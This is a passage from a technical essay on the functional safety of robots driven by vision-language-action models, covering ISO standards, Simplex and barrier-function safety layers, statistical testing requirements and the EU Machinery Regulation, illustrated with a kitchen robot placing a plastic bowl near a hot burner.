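ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, so it wouldn't apply to a robot in a home. Its safety functions also concern the robot's own motion, so they wouldn't verify an owner's claim that a burner is off.

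### Hazards without a fault

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes IEC 61508 and ISO 10218 as part of a tradition that aims to prevent harm from random hardware failures and systematic software faults. A system can still be hazardous when every part works and the software matches its specification. In 2022, ISO published ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), to address this problem in road vehicles.

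The standard covers two kinds of insufficiency, both of which could occur at the stove:

- The performance may be insufficient. Polished steel gives off little infrared radiation, so an infrared sensor may read far too low if the owner has put a steel cover over a hot burner.
- The specification may be insufficient. The rule allows plastic on any surface below 60°C, but this particular bowl may soften at 50.

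A triggering condition is a circumstance, such as the steel cover, that turns an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. A second infrared sensor would not help, because both sensors, though working, would give the same wrong reading of the cover.

Such conditions can matter far more than broken parts. If the robot puts something on the stove ten times a day, and a hot steel cover is in the way one time in 10,000, the robot will get a misleading sensor reading about once every three years. The hardware in the earlier calculation fails dangerously about once in 2,000 years, but that figure excludes errors caused by steel covers.

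ISO 21448 has manufacturers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Engineers redesign the system to address known hazards, then use varied tests and experience on the road to look for unknown ones. The standard has no universal scale like the performance levels, so each manufacturer must set and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk.

The line between insufficiencies and systematic failures is blurred, since Hauke and colleagues also count errors in the specification as systematic. In practice, engineers can find a systematic fault in the software by checking it against the specification, but to find an insufficiency they have to check the specification and the sensors against real-world conditions.

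Misjudging a conflict between an instruction and a sensor reading is usually a failure of this second kind. When π0.5 fetched the original object instead of the one the instruction named, its cameras, processor and motors were working, so more reliable hardware would not have prevented the error.

### The evidence for a voter

To certify a simple voter or comparator, a manufacturer can supply five kinds of evidence. For the two burner sensors, they would look like this:

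- *A complete specification* gives the output for every input. The template that Hauke and colleagues provide also covers response time, loss of power, the conditions for restarting and which safety function has priority if two act at once. The last item would settle whether the arm should freeze or move clear when both a person and a hot burner are close.
- *Bounded behaviour* means that engineers can work out everything the circuit might do. Each sensor's signal is cold, hot or invalid, which makes nine combinations. Only "cold, cold" lets the robot lower the bowl, and the engineers can test all nine.
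- *Fault injection* means causing faults on purpose. Ding and colleagues broke the radio link to their humanoid in four ways, three times each, and it came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve trials can't establish a failure rate, but they do show whether the planned response works.
- *Traceability* links each hazard to a requirement, each requirement to a part of the design, and each part to a test. If someone changes the limit from 60 to 50 degrees, the links show which tests to repeat.
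- *Independent assessment* means that someone other than the designers checks the work. IEC 61508 requires more independence at higher levels, up to a separate organisation.

ISO 13849-1 also requires engineers to check the design against lists of known faults, such as short circuits and stuck contacts. They may exclude a fault that is extremely unlikely, but must record the reason if it isn't obvious.

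This is strong evidence about a narrow question. The comparator handles only two temperatures and a limit because people have already decided what to measure, which objects count as plastic and what temperature is safe. None of the five kinds of evidence would reveal the steel cover unless someone had thought of it.

### When the sensor itself has learned

Conventional fusion becomes harder to certify when one of its inputs comes from a trained network. A light curtain detects any opaque object above a certain size, whatever it looks like. How reliably a camera recognises people depends on their clothing, their posture and the light, and engineers can't list all the combinations.

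Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, tried to fit such a camera system into the existing scheme, with Category 3 and PL d as their goal. Two small computers run in parallel and monitor each other, so that one can keep protecting people while the other restarts. A fixed rule lets the robot continue only if

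$$d(t) \ge v_{\max} T_{\text{stop}} + d_{\text{offset}}$$

where $d(t)$ is the distance to the nearest person, $v_{\max}$ is the greatest speed at which the person and the robot can approach each other, and $T_{\text{stop}}$ is the longest time the system takes to process an image and signal a stop. The margin $d_{\text{offset}}$ is 1.5 times the robot's longest braking distance. A language model helped derive the rule from the standard during design, but it plays no part in the decisions while the robot is running.

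Engineers can use conventional methods to check the rule, the timing and the response to a crashed computer. But the rule's reliability is limited by the accuracy of $d(t)$, and if the network doesn't detect a person, the rule has no distance to compare. If both computers run the same network, close to 100% of such misses could have a common cause.

Suppose a person approaches the robot once an hour and the network misses one approach in 10,000. The stop then fails 10⁻⁴ times an hour, which is too often even for PL a. To stay within PL d, the network could miss no more than one approach in a million. But the calculation behind the performance level covers random hardware failures, so it leaves out missed people. Two reliable computers could therefore have a calculated failure rate within PL d while the system as a whole failed far more often than PL d allows.

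## Can a separate safety layer settle the conflict?

A designer who can't certify a VLA model can put the safety function in a separate component, called a safety layer, that limits or stops the robot's movements. Keeping plastic off a hot burner then doesn't depend on how much weight the model gives the owner's instruction. A safety layer can enforce limits on what it can measure, such as temperature, distance, speed and force, but it can't determine what the owner meant.

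### The Simplex architecture

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of an infusion pump with a button that a patient can press for more painkiller after surgery. Too much of the drug can kill, and nobody can verify that a patient in pain will use the button sensibly, so the pump has to be safe even if the patient doesn't.

Sha's general solution, the Simplex architecture, works for people and for complex software. An unverified controller normally runs the system, with a simple, verified one as a fallback. A monitor rejects any command that might take the system beyond what the fallback can handle and allows all others, good or bad. The fallback doesn't have to complete the task. For example, in an aircraft system that prevents collisions with the ground, the fallback is a preset roll and pull-up, according to *Run Time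 Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

The monitor has to act before the system reaches a limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes between admissible states, which break no limit, and recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely. A car one metre from a wall and driving towards it at 50 km/h is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one.

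Suppose a robot must keep a plastic bowl at least 10 cm above a hot burner. The arm lowers the bowl at 20 cm a second, the monitor checks its height every 0.05 seconds, and the fallback can slow the arm by 1 metre per second every second. The bowl drops 1 cm between checks and another 2 cm during braking, so the fallback must take over once the bowl is less than 13 cm above the burner. If the loaded arm can brake only half as hard as the designer assumed, the bowl may stop only 8 cm above the burner.

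In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) found that such modelling errors matter on a real wheeled robot. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of a path while the researchers injected faults into its main controller. In 4,000 idealised simulations, predicting one step ahead was always enough. The table shows their combined results for the real robot on circular tracks.

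| How far ahead the monitor predicted | Times the fallback took over | Breaches of the 1 m limit | Greatest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one step) | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

They then used a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds to protect a neural network trained by behaviour cloning, the method behind most VLA models. In three runs on an urban test track, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path. A longer look-ahead is safer but makes the fallback interrupt the main controller earlier.

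### Changing a command as little as possible

Simplex replaces the main controller's command entirely. A control barrier function makes a smaller correction. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the method with cars in mind. The designer chooses a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state $x$ that is positive when the state is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem, given here in the notation of *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026):

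$$u^* = \arg\min_{u} \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^\top \left(f(x) + B(x)u\right) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

Here $u_{\text{nom}}$ is the command from the main controller and $u^*$ is the one the robot carries out. The functions $f$ and $B$ describe how the robot moves, so the left side of the inequality is the rate at which $h$ changes under command $u$. The inequality lets $h$ fall, but only slowly when it is close to zero, and the constant $\alpha$ sets how slowly. A robot that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one, as long as some available command always satisfies the inequality.

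Let $h$ be the bowl's height above the 10 cm limit, and let $\alpha$ be 2 per second. The bowl may then descend at no more than $2h$ per second. Suppose the VLA model commands 20 cm per second downwards and 5 cm per second sideways.

- At 30 cm above the burner, the bowl may descend at up to 40 cm a second, so the filter leaves the command alone.
- At 15 cm, the limit is 10 cm a second. The filter halves the downward speed and keeps the sideways movement.
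- At 10 cm, the bowl can move only sideways or up.
- If someone turns on a cold burner when the bowl is 5 cm above it, $h$ is suddenly −5 cm, and the arm must raise the bowl at 10 cm a second or more.

If the arm can rise at only 8 cm a second, the last case has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies when safety limits and motor limits conflict in this way. Jäger and colleagues add that small fluctuations near a limit can switch the correction on and off rapidly, which makes the robot jerk and wears out its motors.

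A filter that corrects one action at a time also fits poorly with a model that outputs actions in chunks. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) applies the constraint to the whole chunk. In its test on a real arm, the robot knocked over a bottle without the filter and went around it with the filter.

### A barrier around one obstacle

In December 2025, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added a barrier function to π0.5. Their system, AEGIS, works in four steps:

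1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the one object most likely to get in the robot's way.
2. A second trained network finds that object in the image, and depth cameras supply points on its surface.
3. The software discards the farthest 20% of the points and fits an ellipsoid around the largest remaining cluster.
4. The filter keeps this ellipsoid apart from another one around the gripper.

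They tested it on SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles such as milk cartons and wine bottles to 16 LIBERO tasks. Each model attempted 1,600 runs, and a run counted as a collision if the obstacle moved.

| Model | Runs without a collision | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 15.1% | 22.8% |
| π0.5 | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% |

The filter raised the success rate partly by keeping the robot from knocking over obstacles, which could fall on the object it needed. It added only about a third of a millisecond to each step.

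AEGIS still had collisions in 22% of runs, although Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the system has picked the right obstacle and the ellipsoids fully enclose both the obstacle and the gripper. They attribute the collisions to failures of these assumptions and to parts of the arm that the filter doesn't cover. For example, if the vision-language model names the milk carton as the obstacle when the arm is heading for a wine bottle, the arm can knock over the bottle without violating the filter's inequality.

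The guarantee therefore depends on two trained networks. The first receives the same instruction as π0.5, so a false instruction could mislead both the policy and its safety layer, a common-cause failure. A temperature probe wired directly to the safety layer doesn't have this weakness.

A filter can also push a model into positions that its training data don't cover. Hu and colleagues saw robots avoid an obstacle and then fail the task. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) tries to prevent this by collecting more varied demonstrations.

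### Two computers watching for people

In April 2026, Huang and colleagues designed a dual-computer system around ISO 13849. It stops a robot when a person comes too close and slows it when a person is somewhat further away. Each computer runs its own person detector, sends the other a regular signal and measures the other's supply voltage.

Huang and colleagues timed 10,000 cycles across three scenes. The system took 35 to 40 milliseconds on average to turn an image into a stop signal, and 58 at most, in which time a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers about 9 cm. They also caused four kinds of fault:

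| Fault | Time to detect it | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| The AI chip hangs | 0.002 s | 0.3 s |
| The supply voltage drops | 0.04 s | 40 s |
| The partner's signal stops | 0.05 s | 40 s |
| A sensor fails | 2.0 s | 1.2 s |

The delay is set at two seconds because a shorter limit would let brief glitches trigger false alarms. A person can walk 3.2 metres in two seconds, so the other computer has to provide protection during the delay. The system has only one working channel during a 40-second restart.

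These tests measured timing and responses to faults, but not how often the detectors miss a person. Huang and colleagues don't claim full certification. They also used a separate workstation to try to detect out-of-place objects and dangerous behaviour. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average scores were 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behaviour, and one set of objects scored only 0.45. The system is much less capable of recognising what is happening in a room than of measuring how far away a person is.

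### What a physical limit can settle

A temperature interlock on the stove doesn't use the instruction at all. If the burner reads hot, the interlock keeps the bowl up, however confident the owner sounds. It responds in the same way to each of the four possible explanations for the conflict:

| Explanation | Effect of the interlock |
|---|---|
| The burner is on | The bowl doesn't melt |
| The burner is off but still hot | The bowl doesn't melt |
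| The sensor is stuck at a high value | The bowl waits for no reason |
| The owner means the other burner | The bowl doesn't melt, but it isn't where the owner wants it |

The interlock controls whether the robot can put the bowl on that burner, which is enough to prevent the damage, but it doesn't determine whether the instruction or the sensor reading is correct, or what the robot should do next. If the VLA model receives no signal from the interlock, it may keep pushing the bowl towards the burner, so the interlock has to report when it blocks a movement.

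The rule also depends on knowing that the bowl is plastic, which the temperature sensor can't detect. If the interlock blocked every object, the robot couldn't put a steel pan on a hot burner. The designer could attach electronic tags to the cookware and have the interlock block everything else. Otherwise, the interlock would need a trained network to recognise plastic, and the guarantee would depend on that network.

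Checking physical limits can still detect a lot of unsafe behavior. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked recorded simulations against limits such as 200 newtons of contact force, a 15-degree tilt for carried objects and 5 mm of movement for objects the robot should leave alone. Fifteen models completed more than 90% of their LIBERO tasks but broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of runs. These limits also depend on the task. A robot has to tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack, so the benchmark drops the tilt limit for that task, and a safety layer would need a way to determine when to do the same.

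Other hazards don't involve exceeding a physical limit. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs safe tasks with dangerous ones that need nearly the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop, or inserting an object into a harmless slot or a power socket. The researchers trained four VLA models only on the safe versions. As the models got better at those, they also completed more of the dangerous ones, and the same problem occurred on a real robot arm. A filter that measures only distance and speed can't distinguish between the two tasks in such a pair.

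The same is true of a bowl that holds medicine. It may weigh as much as a bowl of sweets, and the robot can carry it to a child without exceeding any speed or force limit. A robot that gently fetches the wrong cup also stays within those limits. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) notes that barrier functions assume someone has already specified the hazard, so they miss earlier errors in perception and language. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, consider it infeasible to list every such hazard. They also see no sharp line between physical hazards and hazards of meaning, which differ in how much they depend on context and how long the harm takes to appear. The plastic bowl falls somewhere in between, because a sensor can measure the heat but the robot has to recognise the material.

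### Adding a check on meaning

In February 2026, Kim, Chen and colleagues argued for two separate checks in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*. A decision gate examines a plan before the robot commits to it, and can reject the plan or ask the user to clarify. An action gate, such as a barrier function, then limits each movement. Every command must pass through the guardrail before it reaches the motors. The guardrail should share no weights or training objectives with the model it checks, so engineers can test and update it separately.

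The main objection is that rigid limits stop the robot needlessly. Li and colleagues describe "over-refusal", in which geometric filters block valid movements that come close to a limit. A second gate can make this worse. If each gate wrongly blocks 5% of valid actions and their errors are independent, together they block almost 10%.

Kim and colleagues recognise the problem and give the example of a robot carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot while it holds the pan. Their decision gate would instead let the robot continue if the action gate can keep the pan at least 1 metre from the child. The robot would then slow down and put the pan somewhere farther away. For an object that could only bump into someone, the required distance is 0.3 metres. *CRA* (2026) similarly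 uses visual reasoning to adjust a navigation filter to the risk each object poses.

This avoids a dangerous stop, but the action gate's limit then depends on a trained model recognising a child and a hot pan. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such models often share training data with the models they check, so both may make the same mistake. *HazardArena* put a vision-language model in front of a VLA model to block dangerous actions, and found that this layer inherited the vision-language model's blind spots.

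*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that foundation models help describe the scene and suggest plans, but not directly control the robot. A Simplex layer would protect the system while it runs. Each part that interprets sensor data would also have to report "unknown" when it can't be relied on, much as the stove constraints treat a missing temperature reading. A VLA model that turns images and words directly into motor commands doesn't fit this design, so adopting the design would take more than adding a safety layer.

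### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Cutting the power is the last fallback for most machines, but it makes a walking humanoid fall over. In their August 2026 study, Ding and colleagues call this problem the "fail-passive gap".

The humanoid has no equivalent of the power switches in a conventional emergency stop. A stop signal goes to a computer that isn't rated for safety functions, and the maker's balancing software has to bring the robot to a standstill. If the signal arrives mid-step, the robot generally has to put its foot down before it can stand still, and stopping too abruptly can make it fall.

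Simplex needs a verified fallback, and this robot doesn't have one. Ding and colleagues discuss a trained monitor that predicts whether a humanoid can still stop without falling and intervenes in time. That could reduce falls, but it doesn't supply the failure rate that a safety assessment requires. For now, they recommend keeping the robot to walking speeds from which it can recover its balance, and providing physical protection in case it falls.

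## Can learned arbitration meet the same standards?

Even with a temperature interlock on the stove, a trained network would usually have to recognise the plastic, and the VLA model would still determine how much the owner's statement "it is off" affects the movement. Before a manufacturer relies on this learned arbitration to prevent injuries, it needs evidence comparable to that for a certified voter. This includes a complete specification, bounded behaviour, fault injection, traceability and independent assessment, plus good reason to think that redundant channels rarely fail together.

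### Specifying an open-ended task

The specification of the comparator for two burner sensors gives an output for each of the nine input combinations. A learned arbiter takes in sentences and images, so nobody can specify its output for every possible input. Even the lists of conflict types from Yeke and colleagues and from Hou and colleagues are incomplete, since neither includes a faulty sensor.

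Designers can instead specify the outcome with a rule such as "no plastic on a surface above 60°C", which applies to every possible instruction. But to test a network against that rule, they must define "plastic" in terms of images. The only practical definition is a set of labelled examples, so the specification doesn't cover anything the examples leave out.

Zheng and colleagues recommend writing a contract for each trained component that lists the conditions it needs and the properties its output should have. A contract for a plastic detector might require a camera frame less than a tenth of a second old and an object that is at least 90% visible. Under those conditions, the detector would have to output "plastic", "not plastic" or "unknown", and mislabel plastic as "not plastic" no more than once in 10,000 objects. Someone would still have to show that the detector meets the contract.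 A contract for how far to believe an owner is much harder to write, because that depends on who is speaking, when they last looked at the stove and what could burn.

### Independence inside one network

Li and colleagues explain that most VLA models process vision and language together in one language backbone, so they have no separate vision and language outputs to compare.

A designer could still ask the model two questions, such as whether a white bowl is in view and whether the instruction is feasible. Suppose each answer is wrong 5% of the time. If the errors were independent, both answers would be wrong in 0.25% of cases. If half of the errors had a common cause, both would be wrong in about 2.6% of cases, ten times as often. Since the same weights produce both answers, 2.6% is the safer assumption.

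A second model helps less if it shares the first model's vision encoder. Developers often leave a pretrained encoder frozen or adjust it only slightly, so different robots can have nearly identical ones. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) warns that a weakness in a widely used encoder carries over to every system built on it. A temperature probe is a better second channel than another camera-based model, at least when measuring temperature can settle the question.

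### What verification can prove

Engineers formally verify a neural network by proving that its output stays within a limit for every input in a given range. In 2017, researchers at Stanford did this for networks designed for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 neurons, about 13,000 weights and five inputs, including another aircraft's distance and speed. The researchers proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

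Each neuron in these networks either passes on a signal or outputs zero, so 300 neurons can form up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Verification software rules out large groups of patterns at once, but the computation can still grow very quickly with network size. Later tools have verified some image classifiers with more than 100 million weights, but only against very small changes to a given image. OpenVLA has 7 billion weights, about 500,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

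Zheng and colleagues describe severe problems with proving properties of foundation models, both because the models are so large and because it is hard to specify what to prove. Distance and speed are physical quantities, so a proof about a range of them covers real encounters between aircraft, but "there is no white bowl" doesn't correspond to any simple range of pixel values. A proof that covers every slight change to one photograph of a bowl doesn't cover the same bowl seen from the other side. For now, engineers can bound a VLA model's movements with an external filter, but they can't prove that the model will settle a conflict between an instruction and a sensor reading correctly.

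### Faults, traces and assessors

Fault injection works on learned models, and Suh and colleagues used it when they froze π0.5's cameras. But the results generalise less well than they do for a comparator, which follows a known rule and so will handle the same stuck sensor correctly again. A VLA model's response depends on what the image shows, so it may handle one frozen image safely and fail with another.

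Traceability is harder to achieve. A comparator stores its temperature limit as one number, but no single weight in a VLA model contains the limit. Retraining the model to use a lower limit can change any of its other behaviour, so engineers have to repeat every test. The manufacturer can record the inputs, outputs and model version for each movement, but engineers can't tell from these records why the model followed the owner and not the sensor.

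An independent assessor can examine a learned model, but needs criteria for passing it. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, drew up 149 criteria for industrial use, including safety, speed and perception. They applied them to 324 models with the help of a language model, whose judgements they checked against experts'. Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria, and most models did well in just a few areas. The criteria measure general readiness for industry, so a model could meet many of them without being safe enough for a particular function.

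### Three million hours without a failure

If engineers can't prove what a model will do, they can test it for a long time. Suppose dangerous failures happen at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$, the test has to be long enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

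For a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit for performance level d, this takes 3 million hours. The performance levels cover random hardware failures, so passing such a test wouldn't qualify a model for a level, but they are useful for comparison.

| Rate to rule out, per hour | Upper limit of performance level | Hours needed with no failure | Time for 1,000 robots running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
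| 10⁻⁴ | a | 30,000 | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | b | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 million | 6 weeks |
| 10⁻⁶ | d | 3 million | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | e | 30 million | 3.4 years |

A single failure during the test raises the 3 million hours to 4.7 million.

The test hours must also contain the same mix of situations as real use. Most hours in a kitchen contain no dangerous conflict, so engineers could save time by staging conflicts one after another. If such a conflict occurs every ten hours in real use, a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour allows one wrong response in 100,000 conflicts. A test would need about 300,000 conflicts in a row without a mistake.

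Published tests are far smaller. ELLSA, the model trained to refuse aloud, rejected all 160 defective instructions in its test. This shows only that, with 95% confidence, it misses fewer than 1.9% of such instructions. If a conflict occurred every ten hours and every miss were dangerous, ELLSA could still fail dangerously about 19 times as often as performance level a allows.

Showing that the staged conflicts resemble real ones is much harder than running enough of them, since 300,000 simulated conflicts is only about 20 times as many runs as Hou and colleagues gave each model. Suppose the test leaves out a kind of conflict that makes up one in 1,000 real cases, such as a steel cover hiding a hot burner, and the model gets half of those wrong. It would then fail 5 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, 50 times the limit, even with a perfect score on the test.

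A retrained model has to be assessed again, because the earlier evidence applies to the old weights. Google announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 about four months after version 2. A 3-million-hour test of version 2 would have taken 1,000 robots roughly that long. Engineers can quickly repeat simulated conflicts on a new model, but a perfect score is much weaker evidence if its developers used the same conflicts to train or adjust it. Engineers can't replay the hours from real kitchens in the same way, because a new model would move differently and change what happens next.

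### Standards and methods for machine learning

Standards bodies have begun to adapt functional safety to AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, covers three uses:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a network that detects people and triggers a stop
- a conventional safety function that protects people from equipment controlled by AI
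- AI as a tool for designing safety functions

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop the first under existing safety standards. The second needs additional methods that engineers can identify. For the third, they can't yet identify methods that would be sufficient. Open-ended arbitration by a VLA model seems to belong in the third class.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements and a manufacturer can't certify a robot against it. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts. DIN, the German standards body, says on its project page *Artificial intelligence* that Part 1 contains requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will give examples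 and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

For cars, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which works alongside the existing standards for vehicle faults and for hazards that arise without a fault. A robot maker could borrow its methods, but the document doesn't cover kitchen robots.

UL 4600, first published in 2020 mainly for self-driving vehicles, instead requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a product is acceptably safe. It lists many hazards and common mistakes that the argument has to address and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't prescribe a design or a test score. After the product goes on sale, the manufacturer must also monitor whether the case's assumptions hold. For example, a safety case for the kitchen robot might assume that a steel cover hides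 a hot burner no more than once in 10,000 uses. If customer reports showed it happening once in 500, the manufacturer would have to revise the case.

The most detailed method for a single trained component is AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021. It builds the safety argument in six stages, shown here for a plastic detector:

1. Define the detector's role in the robot's safety, and the conditions in which it has to work.
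2. Turn that role into measurable requirements, such as missing no more than one plastic object in 10,000, including in steam.
3. Show that the training and test data cover those conditions.
4. Justify the choice of model and the way it was trained.
5. Verify the finished model against the requirements, using data that played no part in training.
6. Install it in the robot and check that the whole system still works safely, including when the camera fails.

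AMLAS suits a narrow detector better than a VLA model. Li and colleagues describe one popular training collection with about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions, and the underlying vision-language model has also learned from web data. A kitchen-robot manufacturer would struggle to show what these data cover, and would still need a measurable requirement for settling conflicts between instructions and sensor readings. UL 4600 and AMLAS can both organise the evidence for learned arbitration, but neither removes the need for millions of representative hours or an equally strong substitute.

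### The European rules from January 2027

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The European Union's stated reasons are these components' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data.

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A network that keeps learning after it is sold clearly qualifies, but most VLA models have fixed weights by then. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that these count too, because they evolved during training and remain just as hard to predict. The recitals, which explain the Regulation's purpose, exempt software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only for certain automated functions. A network with fixed weights can no longer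 learn, but nobody programmed its functions line by line, so both readings are defensible. The European Commission is preparing a guide that might settle this. According to IBF Solutions' *News on the future guide for the Machinery Regulation*, the Commission published four chapters in the autumn of 2026, but the editors had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions.

Whatever "self-evolving" means, errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and neither must reasonably foreseeable human errors. An owner wrongly believing that a burner is off seems a clear example of such a human error. If a self-evolving machine operates with some autonomy, the manufacturer must also keep it within a defined task and space, and make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year. Where relevant, the machine must communicate to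 its operators what it is going to do and why. A VLA model that outputs only movements would need another component to do this.

The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover software updates that the manufacturer already foresees. Anyone who makes an unforeseen change must carry out a new conformity assessment if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs significant new protective measures. Retraining a model therefore doesn't automatically require a new conformity assessment, even though it weakens the statistical evidence.

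The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added another set of requirements. In July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI, partly because the supporting standards were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Under the same amendment, most of these rules will not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For about 18 months, manufacturers will have to meet the Machinery Regulation without those detailed AI requirements. Harmonised standards on AI under the Regulation were also not yet available in 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes*.

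A home robot may be exempt from all these requirements. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment cover them, though it is debatable whether a general-purpose robot counts as a "household appliance". The exemption does not apply to a robot in a restaurant kitchen.

### Letting a learned arbiter carry a safety function

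The best argument for trusting a learned arbiter with a safety function is that some dangers can't be recognised any other way. For example, even a perfectly verified temperature limit wouldn't stop a robot from handing a child a bowl of medicine. European law allows machine learning in safety functions, subject to outside assessment. A large fleet could also collect 3 million hours of operation in a few months, which was never practical for a manufacturer with a handful of prototypes.

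The case that learned arbitration can meet the same standards is most convincing for a narrow function with a modest target. A plastic detector could have fixed weights, a measurable requirement and a test of 30,000 representative hours, which is enough to rule out a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. The case is much weaker for a model that has to settle any conflict between any instruction and any sensor reading. Its specification is incomplete, its developers replace it often, and existing models still complete tasks whose premises are false.

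### Keeping it under a certified layer

Under a certified safety layer, the model can arbitrate in any way within fixed limits. Zheng and colleagues favour this arrangement, and it matches the second use in TR 5469. The layer is small enough for engineers to supply all the evidence required for a voter, and that evidence remains valid when developers retrain the model.

However, the layer still can't recognise the medicine, and the accident rate can change even if nobody changes the layer. If the layer fails to block one dangerous command in 10,000 and the model issues such a command once every 100 hours, an accident happens about once in a million hours. If a retrained model issues one every hour, accidents become 100 times as frequent. The manufacturer therefore has to monitor how often the layer intervenes and treat a sudden increase as a warning.

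### Advice that only adds caution

A compromise is to let a learned adviser tighten the certified limits but never loosen them. The robot may then carry out a command only if both the layer and the adviser allow it:

$$\text{allowed} = \text{allowed by the layer} \cap \text{allowed by the adviser}$$

If the adviser misses a danger, the certified limits still apply, so the robot is no less safe than it would be without the adviser. If the adviser recognises the medicine, it can stop the delivery. The manufacturer could use the latest model and update it every week without relying on it in the safety case.

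This works only if stopping is harmless. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and the adviser catches 90% of these but also stops 1% of safe actions. In a million actions, it prevents 90 accidents and causes about 10,000 needless stops. If more than 90 of those stops cause equally serious accidents, the robot would be safer without the adviser. In general, the advice does more harm than good when

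$$h > \frac{s\,p}{f\,(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of actions that are dangerous, $s$ is the share of those that the adviser catches, $f$ is the share of safe actions that it stops, and $h$ is the chance that a needless stop causes an equally serious accident. Here the threshold for $h$ is 0.9%. A humanoid that stops abruptly in mid-step could easily exceed it.

The two sets of allowed commands may also not overlap. Suppose the robot is holding a plastic bowl above a hot burner when a child walks up to the stove. The certified layer requires the arm to move clear within two seconds, but the adviser prohibits all movement near the child. No command satisfies both, so the designer has to decide in advance which one prevails, and either choice carries some risk that the other would avoid.

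The Machinery Regulation's rules for emergency stops address this problem. An emergency stop must end the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it may trigger protective movements where necessary. The control system must also prevent the machine from dropping anything it holds. The adviser should therefore not command a freeze directly. It could instead signal the certified layer to be more cautious, and that layer would select a response that engineers have verified for the robot's current position, such as moving the bowl clear and holding it there. The adviser would then depend on a certified layer, and this approach wouldn't help a humanoid that has no verified way to stop.

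Even a well-chosen response causes delay. If someone having an asthma attack asks for an inhaler and the adviser mistakes it for something dangerous, the robot may hold the inhaler still at a safe distance while the person struggles to breathe.
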